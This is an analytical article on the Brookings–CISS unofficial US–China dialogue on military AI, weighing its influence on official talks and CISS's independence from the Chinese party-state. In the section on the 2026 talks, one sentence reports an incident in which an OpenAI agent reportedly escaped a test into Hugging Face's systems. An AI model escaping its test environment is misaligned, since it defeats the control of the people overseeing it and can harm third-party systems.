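# Tsinghua CISS and unofficial US–China talks on AI: criticisms and assessments

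## The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue and what is disputed about it

The Brookings–CISS dialogue is a series of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since October 2019. Most participants are academics, think-tank researchers, retired officers and former officials. They discuss questions such as how much control a human should keep over an AI-enabled weapon and how two militaries might avoid a war that starts with a machine's error. Nothing they agree on binds either government.

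### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one talks are official talks between governments, such as the meeting in Geneva on May 14, 2024, where officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department met a Chinese delegation to discuss the risks of AI. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Chinese officials came from five government bodies and a Communist Party foreign-affairs office.

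Track two means unofficial talks between experts and former officials. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses the scholar Peter Jones's definition, which is informal contacts between private citizens or groups of them. It uses "track 1.5" for unofficial talks in which some government officials take part. In August 2026, the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, hosted one such meeting in Beijing for about 40 people, including Chinese government officials (Feng, 2026, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*).

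Brookings and CISS both call their series track two, but it comes close to track 1.5 at times. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), written by two CISS researchers, says that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. At the tenth meeting, a researcher from the US National Defense University, which the Pentagon runs, moderated a session. The series remains unofficial because nobody at the meetings has authority to speak for a government or its armed forces.

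Governments have reasons to put up with this. R. David Edelman, a former US official and a member of the American team, gave two in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026). The first is that outsiders can try out an idea, and a government that dislikes the result can deny involvement. The second is that officials rarely have time for long dialogues and detailed studies, so they must rely on people who do. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, stressed candor. Before leaving for a different US–China meeting, he told Vincent (2024), in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that the point was to have discussions the two countries might be unable to have officially.

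Xiao and Zhu add that unofficial contacts can continue when official diplomacy runs into trouble. The dates of the talks partly support this. The Biden administration held one formal AI meeting with China, in May 2024, and the two governments did not agree to resume talks until May 2026. The Brookings–CISS teams met five times between those dates.

Deniability makes the results harder to judge, because a government that can disown an unofficial idea can also adopt it without saying where it came from, or ignore it without saying so. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center and helps lead the dialogue, said in the same podcast that he had met skepticism about track two both inside and outside government. Edelman answered that track two could never claim more access than track one, but the hope was that it would contribute better ideas.

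### CISS and the two founders

Tsinghua set up CISS on November 7, 2018, less than a year before the first meeting with Brookings. On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes, lists it as a university affiliate, and its staff overlap with Tsinghua's teaching departments. CISS names Da Wei, a professor in the Department of International Relations, as its director, and the dean of the School of Social Sciences is among its advisers. The center does policy work as well as scholarship, and says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors."

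Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is the founding chair of CISS and began the dialogue on the Chinese side. Her American counterpart was John Allen, a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, later took over the American delegation.

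### From Beijing in 2019 to the fourteenth round

Several people have described how the dialogue began, most of them in Brookings' 2025 webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traced it to July 2019, when Tsinghua hosted an international peace forum with a special session on AI. Xiao recalled that people from Brookings asked Fu afterwards whether the two sides could start their own dialogue. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose foundation helps pay for the series, traced it to an earlier conversation he had with an unnamed "very senior leader." The two accounts may describe different stages of the same process.

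Chris Meserole, who helped launch the project at Brookings, explained why it began. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had convinced many people that AI was advancing quickly, and talk of an arms race was common in both capitals. The two countries had little trust in each other and communicated very little about the subject. Meserole worried that each would misread the purpose of the other's military AI and that they would end up in a conflict neither wanted. A two-sided dialogue seemed like the right place to start because, in his reading of nuclear history, useful norms emerged between the two leading powers first and reached other countries later.

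The first meeting took place in Beijing in October 2019, the second in Munich in February 2020, and the third online in October 2020 because of the pandemic. Each lasted a day. The teams kept all three confidential until that December, when the founders described them in a pair of essays, Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Allen listed four subjects:

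- whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons;
- how human oversight and the legal principle of proportionality (limiting force to what the military aim justifies) could prevent unintended escalation;
- whether some data should be off limits for training such weapons;
- what part the two countries should play in making international norms.

In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written for Brookings, Hass and Kahl say that the two sides "met in neutral countries on a regular basis." But the first meeting was in Beijing, and calling Germany and Italy "neutral" is generous because both are US allies. Kahl's later phrase, "third countries," is more accurate for the in-person meetings after the first.

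Xiao and Zhu claim that the teams kept meeting twice a year even when relations were at their worst. This is nearly right, since the third meeting was in October 2020 and the ninth was in Munich on February 18, 2024, an average of one about every seven months. Much less public information is available about the fourth to eighth meetings than about later ones.

From 2024 the hosts published more about the dialogue. CISS (2024) reported that the tenth round, in Bali that June, brought together more than 30 people for a simulated crisis and sessions on AI terms, AI companies and the official talks that had just begun. The eleventh, in Venice in October, covered the catastrophic risks of advanced AI and disinformation, according to CISS (2024). The teams then met in Munich in February 2025 and in Dubai that November. They returned to Munich in February 2026 for the fourteenth round, with more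 than 40 people. According to CISS (2026), they discussed losing control of AI systems, misuse by non-state actors, and the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security, an agenda quite different from the targeting questions of 2019. The total was still fourteen rounds in June 2026, when Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked back over the series in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

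### Who comes, and what they do there

CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), has the fullest list of Chinese participants, with 17 names. Most are academics, from fields that include international relations, military law and human–computer interaction. Two are retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University, and one directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified." That description leaves unclear whether they are serving officials, company staff or private individuals, which matters for judging how close the discussions come to the Chinese government.

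The publicly recorded American participants include former officials such as Kahl, Hass and Edelman, and university researchers such as Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. People from companies have also taken part, including Michael Sellitto of the American AI developer Anthropic, who spoke at two of the Bali sessions.

The organizers have tried in a few ways to keep the talks from becoming an exchange of official positions. In the early rounds, for example, each team circulated memos beforehand. Meserole thought the most useful memos described how each side believed AI systems fail. He reasoned that a country which thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers will expect the rival to rush, and will be tempted to skip its own safeguards to keep up. A memo showing that the rival does understand them gives the country less reason to do so. This is plausible,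 but it depends on the participants who wrote the memos having some influence over the people who build and buy the weapons.

Schneider's scenarios began as short hypothetical cases and grew into games. In the in-person games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team, and Schneider wrote the cases so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Sometimes the Chinese side supplied the scenario. Schneider found the differences between the two sides' scenarios informative because they showed which dangers each side took most seriously. The two teams also compiled a glossary of AI terms. Meserole partly credited the dinners and side conversations for the trust between the teams, and thought it lucky that people had met in person before the pandemic forced them online.

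Privacy was a ground rule from the start. Meserole said it reduced the pressure, and Hass and Kahl wrote that discretion would also help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Outsiders mostly get short notices afterwards. The notice for the fourteenth round is three paragraphs long and gives the topics, but not who argued what or where the teams disagreed.

Private donors fund the meetings. Hass and Kahl name the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and Forrest's Minderoo Foundation as funders. Fu and Allen had listed both as organizers in 2020, and their essays appeared in Noema, Berggruen's own magazine. More recent accounts mention only Minderoo, and Kahl said in 2025 that the dialogue would not be possible without it. None of these accounts gives a sum. Brookings says that its publications represent only their authors' views, and nothing in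 the public record suggests that Minderoo has steered the agenda. But Forrest is an advocate as well as a donor. At the 2025 webinar he praised the project's glossary, which he had helped fund, linking it to the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Other unofficial channels

This series is easily confused with others. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together AI scientists from China and the West, who sign public statements about the risks of advanced AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, runs a track-two dialogue on the digital economy with a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund. That dialogue covers semiconductors and wireless networks as well as AI. It is also more open in one respect, as the committee's *U.S.-China Track II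 Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) makes joint recommendations to both governments and lists the delegates.

The Financial Times revealed a third channel in January 2024. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024), relaying that story, reports that the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, and that Tsinghua sent representatives. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that a mediation group convened the talks and that large Chinese technology companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend.

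CISS has other partners. CISS (2025) reported that it discussed AI with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in a separate track-two meeting in April 2025, and it also holds a China–Europe dialogue on AI and security. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs has a series with a confusingly similar name, the "China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue." Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* described that series' third meeting. Because these dialogues overlap, an idea that appears in an official statement could have come through any or none of them.

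### The evidence and the three disputes

Because the meetings are closed, most of what is known about them comes from participants. Every speaker at the 2025 webinar was a member of the dialogue or its funder, and the moderator, Hass, was also a member. In the 2026 podcast, one member interviewed another. Their claims then reappear elsewhere as settled fact, without new evidence. For instance, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* states that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva.

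Participants are still worth listening to, especially when they admit unflattering things about the project, because they don't have much to gain by doing so. Xiao told the webinar that political tension had made progress difficult and to some degree limited. Schneider said that the US had published policies on military AI, while the American side was still waiting for comparable documents from China.

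Three questions remain in dispute. Members of both teams believe their work helped prepare the official talks on AI, but the two governments might have held those talks anyway. It is also unclear how far CISS can speak independently of the party-state, the system in which Communist Party bodies direct China's state institutions, including universities. Finally, people disagree about whether the meetings have produced anything that has made either country more secure.

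## Whether the dialogue prepared the official talks

Members of the Brookings–CISS dialogue have claimed different amounts of credit for the official talks. Hass and Kahl's article for Brookings, published in April 2024, a few weeks before the governments met in Geneva, had "Laying the groundwork" in its title. Hass and Kahl claimed less in the text, where they wrote that the teams had worked discreetly "in part to help lay a path" for the governments. They then reported Biden and Xi's decision to start talks without saying that the dialogue had led to it.

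In *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, CISS researchers Sun and Liu (2024) wrote that existing channels had laid "an important foundation" for direct talks between governments. The channels they listed included the United Nations and the G20 as well as the dialogue with Brookings. Kahl went further on one point in January 2025, when he told the Brookings webinar that the teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that they were "proud to say" Biden and Xi had since endorsed the principle.

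A former senior US official made the boldest claim, speaking anonymously to Vincent in May 2024. Without track two, the official said, AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" on the leaders' list of results from their November 2023 summit. The official argued that AI is complicated, so somebody had to make officials on both sides comfortable with the subject before they would recommend it to their leaders.

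### The witness from the Thailand meeting

This testimony is probably about a different dialogue. The former official was about to attend a meeting in Thailand, held around the same time as the Geneva talks. The article does not name the meeting's convener, but the Brookings–CISS teams met in Munich that February and in Bali that June.

The participants in Thailand also did different work. They had drafted a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons in about 2020 and then moved on to standards for testing military AI. The code resembles the *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems*, which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict-mediation group, drew up over two years with Chinese, American and other experts. The testing standards closely match *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security,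 a Washington think tank. That document summarizes a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished in December 2024 after nearly two years of track-two meetings.

The full white paper is on the website of INHR, which runs its own dialogue. INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), a flyer for an event at the UN in Geneva, dates that dialogue to 2018, about when AI entered the Thailand series. The Thailand meeting was therefore most likely part of INHR's series. This is an inference, but the dates and documents fit INHR much better than Brookings and CISS.

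The two series have participants in common. Zhang Ling, a retired senior colonel on the CISS team, spoke at the INHR event as a participant in that dialogue. Ideas could easily pass between the groups, which is one more reason not to credit either with what governments later did.

The testimony is still useful as evidence about track two in general. The former official described a game in which a weapon kills a pilot from the other country because its algorithm failed. Players saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese," who had until then preferred to discuss broad principles. The white paper gives this some support, because its 22 recommended practices include standards for investigating serious accidents with military AI.

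Track two may well have influenced the Chinese experts who took part, but it is less clear whether it influenced their government. The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards, and the former official talked of briefing old colleagues "over a beer." About the Chinese side, the former official said only that "you hope the same thing happens."

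### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

On November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi met in California and endorsed a government dialogue on AI. China-US Focus (2024), a website on US–China relations, reported that representatives of both governments had spent months preparing that commitment. Sun and Liu write that China's most senior diplomat, Wang Yi, and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met in Bangkok in January 2024 and agreed to hold the first session that spring.

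The session took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The co-chairs were Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times (*China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024). Tarun Chhabra of the White House also co-chaired. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two sides discussed AI's risks and global governance. They issued no joint statement, and the Chinese account showed "very limited consensus," according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Biden administration held no second session, but Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and made the human-control statement.

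Nothing official followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman then announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally confirmed this. The first session took place in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to work on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

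Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25 with an agreement to set up both the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts together. They are almost the same, except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue." "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American title doesn't limit the talks to a future, more powerful technology. Berkowitz noted that neither side made clear which incidents would count.

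*Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, said the next round would take place in November. On November 10, Bessent said in a speech that the two countries would share methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government appears to have confirmed that the November round took place or published an account of it.

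Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. By one of his accounts, humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes," but by the other, the rule covers only a "major military operation." Until the governments publish a text, nobody outside them can tell which is right. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

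### Where the human-control statement came from

The human-control statement is the best test of the claim that the dialogue laid the groundwork for official talks, because the dialogue left a written record of the same idea. If the dialogue helped produce the statement, the experts should have reached the idea before the presidents did, in much the same form, and there should have been a way for it to reach officials. There should also be no simpler explanation for the statement.

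The US position in the statement needs little explanation, because the US had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy. Paul Scharre of CNAS told the Associated Press on the day of the Geneva talks that China's military had made no such promise (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Beijing's agreement six months later is therefore harder to explain.

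The experts agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons before Xi did. Hass and Kahl's April 2024 article for Brookings lists among the teams' shared understandings that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The article appeared seven months before the Lima meeting, so this evidence doesn't depend on what participants recalled afterwards. Schneider told the Brookings webinar that even the earliest scenarios had included AI and nuclear use.

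However, the American promise is older than the article. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when it published the 2022 review, and he later led the American team. The principle may have come into the dialogue from US policy, with the Chinese experts then agreeing to it.

The Chinese record is also thinner than the American one. CISS's interim report, published in the same month as the Brookings article, lists results on risks, terminology, scenarios and governance, but none on nuclear decisions. Xiao and Zhu, also writing that April, came closest when they said that experts from both sides had emphasized the role of humans in managing crises. CISS may have been reluctant to publish a view on nuclear weapons before its government had one. Even so, the clearest evidence that the Chinese team accepted the principle before the summit comes from the Americans.

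The near-exact match in content is weak evidence that the dialogue prepared the official talks, because two groups could easily settle on the same principle separately. The principle fits in one sentence, it was already US policy, and few people would argue for the opposite. Scharre called it "a low bar" for an agreement on military AI.

Both think tanks sent summary reports to their governments and invited official observers, so the dialogue did have a route to officials. No public document shows what those reports contained about nuclear weapons or who in Beijing read them. In April 2024, Xiao and Zhu thought the two governments were unlikely to discuss military AI specifically. They may have been discreet, but their view suggests they did not know that Beijing was about to endorse a rule on nuclear weapons.

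Ordinary diplomacy is a simpler explanation. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that a State Department official publicly urged China in early May 2024 to match the American commitment. The Geneva meeting then gave American officials a chance to press the point in person. According to Brookings, the Chinese experts had accepted the principle by April, but Beijing still had not in mid-May. The known events between then and November were official pressure and official talks, so these are more likely to have been the immediate cause.

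The dialogue could still have helped in a smaller way. If American officials learned from Kahl's team that Chinese experts had no objection to the principle, they had a reason to think asking Beijing was worthwhile. This is plausible and fits the dates, but nobody has shown that it happened.

### Geneva and the talks of 2026

If the dialogue had prepared the official talks, the benefits should have shown in Geneva, since the two teams had been meeting for more than four years by then. But when Edelman remarked in the July 2026 Brookings podcast that the Biden administration's attempt had not gone well, Hass called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. His criticism is unusually strong evidence because he helps lead the dialogue and has every reason to want it to look useful,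 but he was not in government at the time and gave no details.

The months of preparation that China-US Focus describes led up to the November 2023 commitment, so they don't necessarily contradict this. Diplomats can work hard to get two presidents to agree to a meeting and then do too little to plan it. The account also weakens the anonymous official's claim about the 2023 summit, because it shows that the governments were doing their own preparatory work.

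The Geneva talks also largely left out the dialogue's main subject, military uses of AI, which Hass and Kahl had urged the governments to discuss. China afterwards named broader topics, and the White House's list of American agencies at the meeting did not include the Pentagon. In April 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper published by Sandia National Laboratories, still recommended that Washington start an official dialogue on military AI.

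Defenders of track two can fairly answer that unofficial experts don't write governments' agendas. They can explain terms and test ideas, but it is up to officials to use the results. Some results also came too late for Geneva, as the teams did not publish their glossary until that August. But defenders who argue this give up much of the original claim. If the dialogue could not help the two governments agree on what their first meeting was about, it prepared the official talks only in a loose sense.

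Other events explain the 2023 decision to hold official talks at least as well. The dialogue had run for three years with no official counterpart when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Companies in both countries rushed to build similar systems, and on November 1, 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. Biden and Xi endorsed the talks two weeks later.

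The Brookings–CISS meetings continued throughout the two-year gap after Geneva without bringing the governments back to official talks. Xiao Qian, who has been in the dialogue since the start, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that experts were already discussing many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles were "less technical than political." If so, track two can supply ideas but can't create the conditions for governments to use them.

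The 2026 talks also went through different people. The American participants' best-known contacts were in the Pentagon and the foreign-policy agencies, while Bessent's Treasury led these talks and the first session was part of a trade negotiation. The governments' immediate worry was hacking, which gave them reason to talk without a think tank's prompting. In the podcast, Hass named AI-enabled cyber threats and attacks on critical infrastructure as the most pressing issues between the governments. In September, Xiao cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese model helped to contain it.

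The incident channel is the strongest evidence of the dialogue's influence in 2026. On September 3 Xiao proposed that agencies in each country name emergency contact points for AI, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. The governments agreed on a channel about three weeks later. CISS had also reported in 2024 that one of the dialogue's working groups would study crisis control and emergency response. But hotlines are a familiar idea from the Cold War, and the INHR group had also been working on AI accidents. Because Xiao's proposal came so soon before the agreement, it may also reflect what negotiators were already discussing.

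The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, is closer to the dialogue's original subject. The teams had agreed by 2024 that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight. The agreement also extends the 2024 human-control statement, and Xiao quotes Xi calling in July 2026 for AI to remain "always under human control." Bessent's description is the only available account of the agreement, and it does not show whether the experts' work played any part.

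The best evidence would be testimony from officials outside the dialogue, but none seems to be public. Everyone known to have credited track two with shaping the official talks took part in such a dialogue, worked for a host, helped fund one, or was repeating someone who had done so. Because track-two talks are deniable, the lack of outside testimony doesn't prove that the dialogue had no effect. Brookings and CISS sent their governments summary reports that could answer part of the question, especially if they came with a record of who read them. Neither government has released the reports.

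## How independent CISS can be of the Chinese party-state

CISS belongs to a public university and does research for government ministries, and its founder spent most of her career in government. These ties make it useful to Americans who want to reach the Chinese government, but they also give Americans reason to wonder whether its researchers can say what they think.

### Fu Ying's official career

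Fu Ying joined China's foreign ministry in 1978 and became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998. According to CISS's *FU Ying*, she was then ambassador to Australia from 2004 to 2007 and to the United Kingdom from 2007 to 2009. The ministry's *Fu Ying* gives start dates a year earlier for both posts. She was a vice foreign minister from 2009 to 2013, then chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, for the next five years.

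In 2018 she became the committee's vice-chair. A 2019 biography from the Boao Forum for Asia, which holds an annual conference in China, lists that post alongside her role at CISS. She therefore held public office while running the center, and probably still did when the dialogue with Brookings began in October 2019. She is usually described as a former vice foreign minister, which is accurate but omits the committee post. The post did not make her a negotiator, but her American counterpart, John Allen, held no government office.

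Fu has since been linked to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) list her among the notable people who built the association. Their paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Fu's name is not on the association's website, but they judged that she "appears to be closely connected to it" and noted that she wrote a newspaper article about its launch.

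The association's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship to the government. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, later heard that it is under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency (*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*). In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu counts the association among the things China has established to promote global AI governance, and describes China's approach to AI as guided by Xi Jinping's "Thought on Diplomacy."

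Fu's record is that of an insider, who may be able to pass ideas up to China's leaders as well as promote official ones. Singer and colleagues took a speech by Xi as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing those leaders. Their inference concerns the whole group, so it is little evidence of Fu's own influence.

### What studies of Chinese think tanks have found

The most recent of three useful studies is *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, published in 2024 by MERICS, a German institute that researches China. It reviewed the rules for Chinese think tanks, examined four think tanks in detail (CISS was not among them), and analyzed what prominent ones tell foreigners.

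MERICS calls university think tanks "semi-official." They have more freedom in their research than a ministry's own institute, but the university oversees them. The closest case to CISS is the Chongyang Institute at Renmin University, also in Beijing. MERICS found that the university's party committee probably has little effect on the institute's daily management or research topics, but that it can veto activities and discipline staff. If Tsinghua works the same way, CISS researchers can choose most of their questions but know that the university's party committee can block their work.

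Since 2013, Beijing has pushed Chinese think tanks to support its political program, and MERICS concluded that their messages abroad must fit official talking points, even in track-two meetings. At a seminar in October 2023, some Chinese think-tank researchers complained that slow approvals and scripted messages made it harder to persuade anyone abroad.

MERICS also describes how advice reaches China's leaders. They write comments on the reports they receive and can use these comments to request more research, so think tanks compete for their attention. One of its examples is Hu Angang, a Tsinghua professor who explained United Nations and World Bank reports to the leadership. A CISS report on a meeting with Americans could reach leaders the same way, though there is no public evidence that one has.

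MERICS cites one CISS researcher, the retired senior colonel Zhou Bo, as someone whose views on the war in Ukraine seemed to differ from the official line. It suggests that in such cases the writer may be brave, the authorities may tolerate the dissent because it is useful, or they may have arranged it. But Zhou argued in his articles that China was restraining Russia from steps such as using nuclear weapons. Beijing had little reason to object to that argument, so his case is weak evidence that CISS staff can disagree with the government.

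*Think Tanks*, an older chapter in a Hoover Institution report on Chinese influence, is more critical of Fu personally. It draws on interviews in 2018 with 17 analysts at 11 American think tanks, including Brookings. Several said that Fu worked hard to get the best outcome for China from joint projects, mainly by choosing partners sympathetic to Beijing and keeping out people with challenging views. At one meeting she reportedly said she hoped some of the Americans would enter government, because otherwise the project would not have been worth much.

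These are unnamed Americans' recollections from before the AI dialogue began, and they don't fit its membership very well. Kahl, for instance, had run Pentagon policy while Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips. But Fu's reported interest in future officials is believable, since track two depends on people who can reach a government.

The Hoover Institution also found that Chinese institutions needed central-government approval to host foreigners in China, and that officials vetted the topics and the guests. That rule would have applied to the first Brookings–CISS meeting, in Beijing, but not in the same way to later ones abroad. Another rule generally limited Chinese scholars to one foreign trip a year. In 2024, the dialogue met in Munich, Bali and Venice. If the limit still applied and the same people went each time, the authorities must have made an exception for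 them.

In *Commanding Ideas* (2020), Rolland used published sources to argue that authoritarian governments treat think tanks as tools of propaganda. Rolland's main Chinese examples are networks that promote the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's overseas infrastructure program. Rolland does not mention CISS but does discuss a 2015 article in which Fu asked China's think tanks to follow the party's leadership and work for the country, but also to be "independent and objective." Rolland takes "independent" to mean free of Western ideas, not free of government control. Whatever Fu meant by the word, she did not see it as incompatible with party leadership.

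All three studies predate the current official talks. By June 2026, CISS was openly advertising its government work. The essays by Xiao and colleagues end with a note that CISS does research commissioned by the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. In September, Xiao wrote that Chinese and American researchers were getting fewer opportunities to meet and should not have to fear that taking part would make future travel harder. Xiao did not say which government was to blame.

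### The influence objection and the reply

China hawks, who want the United States to put competition with Beijing ahead of cooperation, can use these findings to make a serious case against the dialogue. American policy experts know to discount what a Chinese diplomat tells them, but they may be less careful with a professor from a famous university, even if the professor has to stay within the same official positions. Rolland describes how people at such meetings could then repeat the message in memos and policy recommendations without realizing where it came from.

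The danger is greater when the Americans are not China specialists. Analysts told the Hoover Institution that they could look after themselves but worried about less experienced colleagues. One described having to talk retired American officers "off the ledge" in another US–China dialogue because they wrongly thought they were being tough. The Brookings team needs experts on weapons and AI, many of whom have probably spent little time studying Chinese politics, though it also includes Hass, a China specialist.

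This argument is about Chinese think tanks in general, and none of the three studies applies it to CISS's work on AI. How well it fits this dialogue depends on what participants said in private.

Supporters can reply that a Chinese partner without official ties would have no officials to report to. There are also very few such partners left. Five professors founded the Unirule Institute of Economics in 1993, and it became one of China's best-known independent think tanks. The authorities forced it to close in 2019, the year the dialogue began. MERICS notes that even Unirule's influence on policy was questionable.

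Participants in the dialogue can expect the Chinese side to report back. A Chinese scholar told one of the Hoover interviewees that a report follows every meeting with an American expert. Brookings and CISS both sent summaries to their governments, and much of the purpose of the talks is to take ideas home. Hoover found no sign by 2018 that Chinese efforts of this kind had significantly changed the American debate over China. Rolland accepts that exchanges can be legitimate and fruitful if the participants understand whom they are dealing with.

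This is a good reason to hold the talks, but it doesn't help Americans judge how much to believe. According to Hass and Kahl, the Chinese team accepted human control over nuclear weapons months before Xi did. Its members may have been giving their own opinion, or Beijing may have let them suggest an idea it was already considering. An American who wants to know what Beijing might agree to would learn more in the second case. But someone trying to find out how Chinese military AI fails would learn almost nothing from a rehearsed answer.

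CISS's access to the Chinese government is also uneven. Sheehan observes that the Chinese best placed to engage with Americans often lack real power, while those with power often have little experience of dealing with foreigners or little wish to. Sheehan was writing about government agencies, but this is probably even more true of a university center. The three ministries that CISS names as clients do not include the Cyberspace Administration, which writes most of China's binding AI rules, the planning commission that coordinates AI policy, or the defense ministry, although the dialogue's first topic was weapons. CISS may have other clients, and its team includes retired officers, but its named ties are stronger with diplomats than with the people who regulate or use AI.

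### Comparing CISS with People's Daily

One way to test CISS's independence is to compare its writing with the party's. People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (June 4, 2026) under "Zhong Sheng," a pen name it uses for its views on foreign policy. CISS's collection of five essays came out the same month. Its contributors were Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting of CISS, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, and Qi Haotian of Peking University.

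The closest match is in the collection's unsigned introduction. Both the introduction and the newspaper call for the two countries to work together so that AI benefits "the progress of human civilization" and the world's "shared well-being." The wording is too similar to be a coincidence. One may have copied the other, but more likely both used a phrase from an official statement.

The essays themselves have more to say:

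| Subject | People's Daily | CISS collection |
|---|---|---|
| Track-two talks | Cites them as proof that the two countries can work together | Calls for more of them, and Qi says they have had "tangible policy impact" |
| US technology controls | Attacks limits on chips, investment and cloud services | Xiao makes a milder complaint that Washington treats AI too much as a security contest |
| Military AI | Does not discuss it | Sun and Qi make specific proposals |
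| US rules on autonomous weapons | Does not discuss them | Qi finds American principles close in spirit to China's |
| Drawbacks of China's approach | Names none | Lu names two, but the CISS staff name none |

Some of the proposals are practical. Sun writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and suggests using track two to discuss which other strategic weapons should stay under human control. Qi lists what the two governments should tell each other during an AI accident, including when it happened, how confident they are about who caused it, and what they have done to contain it. Dong wants both governments to have a few hours to check a suspected fake video before either responds politically. None of these proposals contradicts Chinese policy, but they are far more useful to a negotiator than the newspaper's call for cooperation.

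There is much less criticism of Beijing. Lu says that China's approach to advanced AI brings rising coordination costs and makes breakthroughs hard to predict. Qi says that neither country is willing to look weak in military AI. Neither works at CISS. The three CISS authors don't criticize any Chinese policy in the collection, though one of them, Xiao, tells Washington to change its mindset.

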